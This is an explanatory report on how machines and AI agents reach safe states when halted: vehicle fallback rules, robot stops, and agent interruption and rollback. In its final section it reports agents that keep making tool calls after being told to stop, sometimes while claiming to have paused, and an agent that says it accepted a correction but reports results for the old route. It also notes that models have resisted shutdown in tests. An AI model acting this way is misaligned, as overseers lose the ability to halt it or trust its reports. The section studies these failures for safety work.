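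If the planner fails while the car is travelling at 18 m/s, the car can follow its stored plan, which has six half-second steps of full braking. The car slows to 15 m/s, then 12, 9, 6 and 3, and stops after three seconds and 27 metres. This requires no new decision, but the plan and the brakes must still be available after the failure. If the plan is in the memory of a computer that has lost power, or if the brakes use the same power supply as that computer, the car has no fallback.

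A short plan is enough for lasting safety if it ends in the terminal set, which *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) defines as a set in which a known controller is guaranteed to keep the system. This set can be small. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), which presents an earlier version of the method, describes the set as providing "infinite safety" once the finite plan has ended. According to the 2021 survey, a filter can also plan a return to states that the system has already visited safely.

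In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the main controller must propose a sequence of future actions that leads back to the region where the backup works. A monitor simulates each sequence and treats the controller as faulty if the sequence does not reach that region. The system then carries out the last sequence that passed and stays with the backup from then on.

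*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares three ways to represent the safe set. Engineers can calculate it in advance, describe it with a formula called a barrier function, or have the controller show that the present state belongs to it by finding a successful plan. A barrier function B is positive inside the safe set, and the controller may reduce it only by a limited fraction at each step. If that fraction is 10% and B is the car's spare stopping distance, a car with 20 metres to spare must keep at least 18 after the next step. A barrier function requires little computation, but engineers have to find a valid formula first. Planning doesn't need this formula, but the controller must solve an optimisation problem at every step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) reports that a filter based on planning can keep a racing vehicle safe under any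 unsafe control signal.

### Reaching a minimal-risk set

Filters of this kind let a machine continue its task. After a serious fault, an automated vehicle may have to give up its trip and reach a minimal risk condition. Zheng and colleagues define this as a set M, typically of passively safe stopped states. A valid fail-safe policy has to satisfy two conditions for some finite number of steps N:

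- the vehicle is in an acceptable state at every step up to N
- it is in M at every step from N onwards

The definition also assumes that some controller can keep the vehicle in M. It sets no upper limit on N, so even a plan that takes three hours qualifies. Designers still have to compare N with how long the remaining equipment will last, as airlines do when they plan a diversion over the ocean.

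Zheng and colleagues warn that many of these guarantees assume that other road users behave as the model predicts, for instance by obeying traffic rules. If they do not, the emergency manoeuvre might cause a collision. The car in the example needs 4.5 seconds to stop from 24 m/s. In that time, an oncoming vehicle in the same lane at 15 m/s would cover 67.5 metres, which is farther than the car can see. The oncoming vehicle could also hit the stopped car.

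The planner can prepare for several possibilities before it knows which will happen. Suppose a pedestrian may be standing behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. If a car travelling at 24 m/s brakes only after detecting the pedestrian, it would reach the pedestrian at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) despite full braking. If the planner allows for the pedestrian, the car first slows to 19.1 m/s, from which it can stop in 40 metres. It then brakes or drives on once it can see behind the van. In the review's version of this method, the possible plans share the same actions until the car can tell the cases apart, and each plan must end in a control-invariant set.

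### What can break the proof

The guarantee applies to the model, and the real machine may differ from it. If the model uses a braking rate of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3, the car needs 108 metres to stop from 24 m/s. It would hit an obstacle 60 metres away at 17 m/s (61 km/h), even though every check had passed.

A small error can leave a predictive filter without any valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem that always has a solution because it lets the system violate the limits. That solution steers the system back to states from which the original filter works again. This is useful if the limits include a buffer, such as the space between a lane marking and a wall, but it cannot undo a collision.

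Designers can also assume the worst about everything they don't know. The machine may then satisfy its safety proof but be useless, because it won't move if no action is safe against everything the people around it could do. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The fallback also needs a destination, such as an airport within a twin-engine airliner's diversion limit. For the peroxide store, the terminal set is safe only while the refrigeration runs. A proof that cooling will keep the store safe has to include the electricity supply in the state, because otherwise it assumes the power won't fail.

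Finally, the backup has to keep working despite the fault that triggers it. Zheng and colleagues describe a navigation system that switches to a fallback using only motion sensors when its cameras fail. A second program that used the same cameras would not help. The review also points out that many methods assume instant fault detection, whereas a sensor may drift slowly out of adjustment. At 24 m/s, a vehicle travels another 2.4 metres for every additional tenth of a second before the backup starts.

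### Backups in guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to advanced AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. They also suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and disabling the AI if any appear.

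They recognise that disabling the system may be dangerous, as with a self-driving car in use. The system therefore needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. But the backup takes over when the world model is already in doubt, so a proof of its safety based on the same model may not hold either. In their driving example, the backup has a narrower specification and uses a model with weaker assumptions.

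Those weaker assumptions must also restrict the main controller. If the backup assumes wet-road braking at 3 m/s², the car must never exceed 17.5 m/s with 60 metres in view, even when the main controller treats the road as dry. At a higher speed, the backup would take over in a state its proof does not cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited period. When the period ends, operations stop or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the AI again. The system has to begin that move early enough to finish before the approval expires, because otherwise the expiry can cause another unsafe stop.

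Shorter periods are easier to verify and leave less time for the model to be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, a 4.5-second stop is safe with a probability of more than 99.99%. For a state that needs active control for 24 hours, the formula gives a lower bound of only 42% on the probability of staying safe. The true probability may be much higher, but the comparison favours quickly reaching a passive safe state over holding a state that needs control indefinitely.

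The main objection is that the world may be too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because a safety proof has to cover every course of events that matters, while a dangerous plan requires predicting only one of them well. The approach is most convincing for machines with known physics and a nearby safe state. It is less convincing for an AI agent halted halfway through a payment, because part of the state is in other organisations' computers.

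The Safeguarded AI programme, backed by £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to test such guarantees in practice. The original plan was to train AI controllers that came with proofs and use them in physical systems such as electricity grids. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the revised plan, moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the first application. Ammann, the programme's director, says the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and because timely international agreement on using powerful AI only behind such safeguards had become less likely.

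The revised plan still describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup that engineers certify together, but as one of many possible applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, while first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for cybersecurity work. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so it may end without testing a certified backup on a large physical process.

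## Automated vehicles and robots: choosing where and how to stop, since 2014

Stopping an automated car, like stopping a train, removes only the hazards of its own motion. A driver approaching at 110 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 124 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until it is 100 metres away, that driver will hit it at about 61 km/h despite full braking.

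Stopping in some places is more dangerous than stopping in an ordinary traffic lane. On a level crossing, the car may be in the path of a train that needs a kilometre to stop. In a tunnel fire, it can trap the people behind it when smoke leaves them few ways out. A car that blocks a fire engine endangers people several streets away. San Francisco's fire chief told state regulators in August 2023 that the department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work so far that year.

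### What counts as a minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), first issued in 2014, defines the levels of driving automation. It describes a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE calls the response that leads to this condition the fallback. Other standards call the response a minimal (or minimum) risk manoeuvre when it is automatic.

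At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves, for instance where there is a clear shoulder, but they are not required to be able to do this everywhere. At Levels 4 and 5 the automated system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, for example by using a backup electrical supply if the main one fails.

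A failure may also disable the automated system completely. A separate function of the vehicle can then brake it to a stop in its path. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as a fallback. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, points out that either a fallback or a failure mitigation strategy can stop a vehicle in its path. Two cars stopped in the same lane may therefore be in equal danger, although only the one stopped by a fallback has officially reached a minimal risk condition.

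The definition sets no upper limit on the remaining risk, so it covers a car in a live lane as well as one back at its depot. An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes an earlier proposal to clarify the term with a hierarchy of conditions. Without such a ranking, "minimal" can mean just the lowest risk the damaged car can still reach, which may be too high for the car's state to count as safe.

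### Ways to stop, and what each one needs

ISO (2024) divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the shoulder. The two simplest are the straight stop and the in-lane stop. Vehicles with more equipment still working can perform more complex ones.

| Option | What must still work | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend; others hit it from behind |
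| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering, a way to follow the lane | Others hit it from behind; it blocks traffic |
| Shoulder stop | The same, plus a view to the side and rear and usually some engine power | A collision while changing lanes; passengers standing beside fast traffic |
| Drive to an exit, parking space or depot | Nearly all driving functions, perhaps at reduced speed | A second failure on the way |

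BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once. An abrupt stop is less dangerous for the shuttle because it is already moving slowly, and it would need the damaged sensor to go anywhere else.

The choice also depends on how long the remaining equipment will keep working. Suppose a backup battery can power the steering and sensors for one minute. At 50 km/h, a lay-by 500 metres ahead is 36 seconds away, but an exit two kilometres ahead is 144 seconds away. The car should use the lay-by even if the exit would be a safer place to stop.

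### Handing the car back to the driver

United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a handover sequence for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorway-type roads. The original rules allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130. The sequence is:

1. The system recognises that it cannot continue and asks the driver to take over. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. Films and other entertainment on the car's own screens switch off.
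2. The system keeps driving, possibly more slowly, and makes the warning stronger within four seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the first request. After a severe failure it may begin at once.
4. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It heads for the stopping place with the lowest achievable risk if it is able to change lanes safely, and otherwise stops in its own lane.
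5. It stays there until a person moves it. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the next time the engine is started.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds allowed for the driver to respond and another 163 metres while braking. The steering, brakes and sensors therefore have to keep working for about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the takeover request. This is a fail-operational requirement, even though the sequence ends with the car at rest.

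The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements. Each sign may be up to 30 seconds old, and the car may then warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before requesting a takeover. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car could take the full 45 seconds to make that request, wait ten seconds more and then brake. From 130 km/h, it would stop 64 seconds after the driver's last sign of attention, having travelled about 2.1 kilometres in that time.

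### How quickly and how well people take over

Most people in experiments take over driving within ten seconds. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People were slower when they held a phone or tablet or were doing a task that required looking away from the road. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Because of this practice, the average may be too low for owners who get a takeover request only once every few months.

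An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) to resume control when there was no emergency. The median response took about 4.6 seconds without another task and 6.1 seconds with one, but the slowest took 25.7 seconds. The drivers had little reason to hurry, but under Regulation 157 a car could already have stopped in its lane before the slowest one responded.

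A driver who takes over quickly has not necessarily understood the situation, and the same is true of airline pilots who suddenly have to fly by hand. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave people in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided faster but generally drove worse. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

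Participants in these simulator studies were in no danger, so the exact times may not apply on real roads. The results still suggest that most people can start driving within ten seconds but need longer to drive as well as they normally do. A system that withdraws its help gradually would fit these findings better than one that disengages as soon as the driver touches the wheel.

### The UN rules of 2026

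A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. Those members are expected to start building such rules into national law, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026).

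Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties objected within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

An automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of cars in use.

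The UN now uses the term *mitigated* risk condition. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that if a feature relies on a human to take over and nobody responds, the car must reach this condition by itself. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must do this but not how or where. The car should end up stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space.

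This leaves manufacturers free to match the stop to the failure, but it makes it hard to penalise them for stopping in a bad place. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance that cars should aim for a safe location when they leave the conditions they were designed for, whether or not a human can take over. However, SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not report a car that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. This is a gap in rules that depend on monitoring, because a model that regularly stopped on level crossings might not show up in this category of report.

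China's national standard, published in July 2026, is binding on new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 system whose driver does not respond must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. The system may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

UN members were already discussing changes in October 2026. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and take control back if the car is not being driven safely (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This would help with the period of unsteady steering seen in the simulator studies. A British paper from the same series of meetings lists open questions about the mitigated risk condition, including how to define it and what must happen after a car reaches it.

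### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped with her underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

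Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. In January 2024 they reported that the car had mistaken the impact for a collision at its side, and that it was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor side collision. It reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while doing so. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

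The car pulled over largely as programmed, which would have been a sensible response to a scraped door, but its estimate of what had happened was wrong. Zheng and colleagues note that methods of this type, which react to a fault or event after detecting it, assume that the fault or event is known or has been reliably inferred. This assumption is weakest after a violent impact, because the crash may have damaged the sensors and the most important object may be under the car, outside their field of view.

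A better rule is to treat an impact of uncertain type as a possible injury and keep the car stopped. Some cars with minor damage will then block a lane and may be hit from behind. But the car can still move later, and waiting avoids the irreversible harm of dragging someone. Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023 changed the software so that the car would remain stationary after more kinds of collision.

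In the recall documents, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had one such collision every three and a half months to three years. A fault this rare is hard to find in road tests, but a large fleet would soon encounter it.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not properly disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the collision and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

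### Many cautious stops at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained the stoppages in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The many requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

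Such a system can leave most of a fleet stationary even when every request for help is reasonable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes a staff member 30 seconds. Twenty staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour, so cars hardly ever wait. If a power failure then makes each car ask again after every six minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 2,400 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer on average once every 25 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and stands still for 19, so about three-quarters of the fleet is stationary at any moment.

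This is a common-cause failure of the remote help because the power failure puts every car in difficulty at once. If each car in the example requested help only a quarter as often, the same staff could almost keep up, and the average wait would fall to a minute or two.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic signals more decisively, and that it would improve its emergency procedures. Fewer requests for human checks should shorten the queue, but the cars then have to handle more junctions on their own. During the outage, Waymo also had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. A staged fleet shutdown like this works best if it starts before the streets are full.

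Many robotaxis can stop at once even without a city-wide power failure. On 31 March 2026, about a hundred robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, and the police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. Such a fault can stop cars anywhere, including on fast roads where passengers cannot safely get out.

The new UN rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposed guidance that the rules still permit ordinary behaviour such as waiting to turn. But regulators approve a type of vehicle, while the disruption from one cautious stop depends on how many other cars are stopping nearby. One of the British papers of October 2026 is more relevant to this problem because it suggests possible requirements for how a car must behave when the remote support it expects does not arrive.

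### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid robot on two feet is in an actively held safe state even when standing still, because its motors constantly adjust to keep it upright. If an emergency stop cuts their power immediately, the robot falls. A rigid body 1.7 metres tall, starting from a three-degree lean, takes about 1.4 seconds to reach the ground, and its head lands at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). If it weighs 70 kilograms, the fall releases about 580 joules. A real robot's knees may fold, which changes the direction of the fall but does not make it safe for anyone nearby.

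Brakes that lock the joints when power fails, as on many robot arms, can hold a robot upright if both feet are flat on the floor and its weight is between them. But if the brakes lock in the middle of a step, the robot topples as a rigid body, as in the calculation.

The main alternative is a category 1 stop, in which the robot uses power to reach a stable position before the power goes off. Agility Robotics announced one for its two-legged Digit in 2025. Boston Dynamics offers both kinds of stop for its four-legged Spot. One command cuts motor power immediately, and another lets the robot settle on the ground first. If the 70-kilogram humanoid lowers its centre of mass from 85 to 40 centimetres, the energy a fall could release drops from about 580 to 275 joules.

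A controlled descent takes time and needs working motors, sensors and software. If somebody pressed the stop button because the software was behaving dangerously, the same software should not control the descent, so a simpler, separately checked controller is needed, as in the Simplex architecture. If the robot has trapped a person's hand, keeping the power on may prolong the crushing, but cutting it may drop the robot on them.

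In late 2025, ISO 25785-1 was still a working draft. ISO's robotics committee is writing the standard for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay upright. The existing stop categories do not specify how such a robot should lie down, how long it may take, or how far away people should stand.

Controlled falls have shown promise in tests for limiting damage to the robot, but these results do not measure the danger to people nearby. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned controller that takes over when a fall has become unavoidable. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, it reduced peak contact force by 68% and peak joint torque by 78%, and prevented nearly all impacts on fragile parts. A robot that protects its head and hands as it falls may still hit a bystander, and the controller cannot help after a complete loss of power.

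Factories can avoid much of the difficulty by putting a humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base. Such a robot stays upright without power as long as its load and reach are within limits, so an ordinary stop works. It cannot climb stairs or step over obstacles, but many warehouse jobs require neither.

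## AI agents halted midway: transaction, deployment and physical task, 2024 to 2026

A factory robot on a wheeled base is fairly easy to stop because all its work is in one place, whereas an AI agent may be halfway through several jobs on other organisations' computers. An agent consists of an AI model and a program that runs it. The model only produces text, which can include requests for actions such as booking a seat or running a command. Engineers call these requests tool calls. The program carries out each one, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

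Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, but an agent that stops at once can also cause harm through the work it leaves unfinished.

### What a halt reaches

Suppose someone presses stop while an agent is arranging a business trip. Five kinds of activity may be under way.

| Activity | What stops it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Closing the connection to the model | A half-written plan |
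| New tool calls | The agent's program refuses to send them | Completed steps with no follow-up |
| Calls in flight | Only the service that received them, if it allows cancellation | A payment that may or may not have gone through |
| Scheduled jobs | Deleting each job from the scheduler | An email set to go out tomorrow morning |
| Other agents that this one started | A separate halt for each, or loss of their access | Their own unfinished calls and jobs |

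The EU's AI Act mentions a stop button as one way to interrupt high-risk systems, but such a button may cover only the first two rows of the table. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that talk with their users, treats stopping the speech, recovering the conversation and cancelling an action as separate outcomes. According to the survey, current tests show more clearly whether a system stopped than whether it correctly changed the operation in progress. A customer who interrupts a voice agent therefore can't assume from its silence that it has cancelled the order.

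Even stopping a model's text output takes some care. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) describes a coding agent whose user changes the plan while the model is still working on the old one. The computer running the model must discard output from the old plan, including text waiting to be delivered, but it can keep its processed copy of the project's code for the new plan. The paper's rule is to revoke the old run's authority to affect anything and let the new run reuse whatever is still valid.

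Scheduled jobs and other agents that a task has started are harder to find. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that is carried into every system the task uses, so that an operator could look up everything it had started. Without such a record, the operator has to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

If the operator kills the program immediately, a payment request already on its way can still succeed, but nothing is left to receive the answer. It is usually better to block new calls first, wait a few seconds for outstanding answers, record them and shut the program down last, as in a category 1 stop for a machine.

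### Four responses, step by step

At each step of a task, a designer can choose among four responses to a halt:

- *Hold*: leave the task where it is and keep running whatever it depends on.
- *Go back*: undo the completed steps or compensate for them.
- *Finish*: complete the current step, or all the remaining ones.
- *Hand over*: give a person the task, with a record of what is done and what is uncertain.

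The designer also has to decide how long the response stays safe and who carries it out. The table illustrates these decisions for a flight booking, a database change during a rolling deployment, and physical work by a robot, using assumed times.

| Task | Moment of the halt | Safe response | Time limit | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | The airline has reserved a seat; no payment yet | Hold | 20 minutes, then the reservation lapses harmlessly | Nobody |
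| Flight | The payment request has gone out; no answer yet | Hold, and ask the card company what happened | The rest of the 20 minutes | Payment program |
| Flight | The payment has gone through; no ticket yet | Finish, or refund if the airline refuses | The rest of the 20 minutes | Booking program |
| Flight | The ticket exists; the customer has not received it | Finish | One day | Mail program |
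| Database | The new field exists; every server runs the old code | Hold | Weeks | Nobody |
| Database | Half the servers run new code that writes to both fields | Hold or go back | Days | Deployment program |
| Database | A program has copied 40% of the old records in batches | Hold, then finish from the last complete batch | Days | Copying program |
| Database | The old field is gone, but two servers still need it | Finish by updating the two servers | Minutes | Deployment program and an engineer on call |
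| Robot | A pan of oil is heating on the hob | Go back: switch off the hob | A few minutes | Thermostat or timer |
| Robot | The robot is carrying the hot pan | Finish: put it on the nearest clear, heatproof surface | Under a minute | Separate motion controller |
| Robot | A person blocks the way while it carries the pan | Hold still with the motors on, then hand over | About a minute | Motion controller, then a person |
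| Robot | It has added half the reagent to a reaction that gives off heat | Stop the feed; hold with cooling and stirring | Hours, until the reaction ends | The reactor's own controller |

The right response to a halt can change within seconds. If the agent halts before payment, the operator can leave the booking alone, but if it halts moments later, the customer has paid and has no ticket. For the database, the last step is the most urgent because it cannot be reversed without a backup.

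Only two of the twelve situations are safe if nobody acts, and none of the responses requires the AI model. The designer knows in advance what to do with a hot pan or an unissued ticket, so ordinary software can do it while the model is off. If the robot loses power while carrying the pan at counter height, the pan will hit the floor in less than half a second, so the robot's controller and power supply have to stay on when the model is halted.

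Handing unfinished tasks to people works only if enough of them are available. Suppose a company halts 1,000 booking agents at once, and 100 customers have paid but have no tickets. If each case takes a person five minutes, ten people can settle 40 cases before the 20-minute reservations end. The other 60 customers have paid for seats that the airline can now sell to someone else. It would be better to let the booking program issue the tickets and give people only the cases where it fails.

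The robot cases mostly concern the near future. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by AI models, found no evidence of robots working unattended for sustained periods across a broad, explicitly tested range of tasks. At the next lower level of autonomy, a robot does not need continuous supervision, but a person must respond within a set time when it requests help. The robot needs a safe way to wait for that response, for example while holding a hot pan.

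### How agents respond to an interruption

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey an instruction to stop. The tests simulate jobs such as dispensing medication, running laboratory equipment and automating a commercial kitchen. Someone tells the agent to stop or pause before its next operation. Another AI model, playing a user, then urges it to continue, for instance because the job is nearly finished. A run counts as unsafe if the agent carries on, including when it says it has paused but keeps making tool calls.

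The researchers ran 67 of these scenarios with 12 models, under two sets of instructions. One of their four AI judges, Llama 4 Maverick, rated 12.3% of the runs unsafe on average. Most of the unsafe runs came from Llama 3.3 70B, which had 91% of its runs rated unsafe. The next highest rate was 24.6%, and GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no runs rated unsafe. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the average would be about 5%.

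These are good results for obeying a stop instruction, but they don't show that the stop was safe. The scoring rules count pausing, holding and cancelling as safe whatever the state of the equipment, so an agent could pass by switching off the stirrer in a hot reaction. A better test would also simulate the next hour and score the final state of the kitchen or reactor.

The judge models disagreed about how safely agents change course when a user corrects them. Llama 4 Maverick rated 84.7% of runs in this category unsafe, while GPT-5.4, the main judge, rated the category among the lower-risk ones. In a check of 160 runs from all categories, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 80% of the safety ratings, so some runs are hard for people to judge too.

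*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) gives an example of an agent accepting a correction but not carrying it out. A web agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gives a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old address in the map's "From" field and reports times for the wrong route. The user has to check the form to see whether the correction worked, because the agent's reply can be misleading.

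Agents can also fail to resume a task after an interruption. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) interrupted five voice agents while they were reporting results to a user. On average, they returned to the unfinished report in 74% of cases after a simple pause and in 49% after a question from the user, although every agent answered the question. All five also had trouble keeping track of what they had already said. There is less evidence for robots. According to *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), existing navigation tests for embodied agents do not systematically check whether an agent can resume a task after carrying out another one.

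### When an action gets no answer

A payment that succeeds after the agent's program has died leaves the same uncertainty as a reply lost on the network. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how agents handle lost replies by running each task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, with two small open models, the agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When an agent could do the task normally, it recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Commercial models showed the same gap in a follow-up.

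A plain retry duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The researchers also tried attaching the same unique identifier to every attempt, as payment systems commonly do. The table shows how often the agents recovered on four of the tasks.

| Task | Simple retry | Retry with an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a subscription | 40% | 100% |
| Send a wire transfer | 65% | 100% |
| Change a database's structure | 52% | 73% |
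| Renew a service agreement | 0% | 0% |

The system receiving the service agreement ignored identifiers, so they did not prevent duplicates. The database change never happened twice, even with simple retries, because the database rejected the second attempt. Protection against duplicates therefore depends mainly on the bank or database receiving the request. A company can check whether that system has this protection before giving an agent access.

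When the fault occurred before the action began, all the recovery methods performed similarly and caused no duplicates. But simple retries, identifiers and a local log all did badly when the fault occurred partway through an action made up of several changes. This is another reason to let a call that is already running finish before shutting an agent down, unless the call itself is the danger.

### Checkpoints and private workspaces

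A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's memory and files. It lets the agent resume without starting again, but the latest copy may be a bad one. In an example from *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), an agent saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. If the approval still applies, the agent should resume from the approved version.

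Restoring a checkpoint doesn't change anything outside the agent. If an agent books a hotel and is then restored to a copy saved beforehand, the booking still stands, but the agent has no record of it and may make another. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes research on attackers who exploit this, since a restored agent may repeat an action or regain a permission that was supposed to expire. The survey also says that researchers often propose ways to roll agents back but almost never measure how well they work.

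*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent edits a private copy of the files and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task is complete, the system checks the whole sequence of steps, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. A halt before that point can therefore leave the real files unchanged and the messages unsent.

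The researchers built 45 tasks that each led to a harmful result, such as leaking a password or deleting a large number of files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as checks on individual tool calls, prevented 14, while Cordon prevented all 45. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers designed both Cordon and the tasks. But a plausible reason for the difference is that a check on one message can't detect that the message summarises a secret file.

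In a separate recovery test, Cordon undid failed work in about four thousandths of a second, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git, a common version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could continue in none of the trials. A more thorough Git clean-up allowed 12 to continue.

Cordon also has rules for a crash at each stage. It can cancel a task that has not started executing. If it crashes after approving the changes but before applying them all, it completes them if the saved records match and otherwise restores the old files. If some commands have run and Cordon can't determine how far they got, it hands the task to a person. It resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It can't recall a sent message or undo changes made through tools it does not control.

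### Delaying what nobody can undo

Atomix sorts actions by whether software can reverse them. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, explain it with an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation:

1. The agent makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee.
2. Atomix keeps the email back and tells the agent that it is in a queue.
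3. Once the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of everything the task has read or changed.
4. It waits until no earlier task can still change the same reservations.
5. It then sends the email. If something has failed, it discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

In 500 trials where no email should have gone out, Atomix sent none. A system that relied on compensation alone sent 400, and one that replayed tasks from checkpoints sent 200. All three correctly sent 500 emails that should have gone out.

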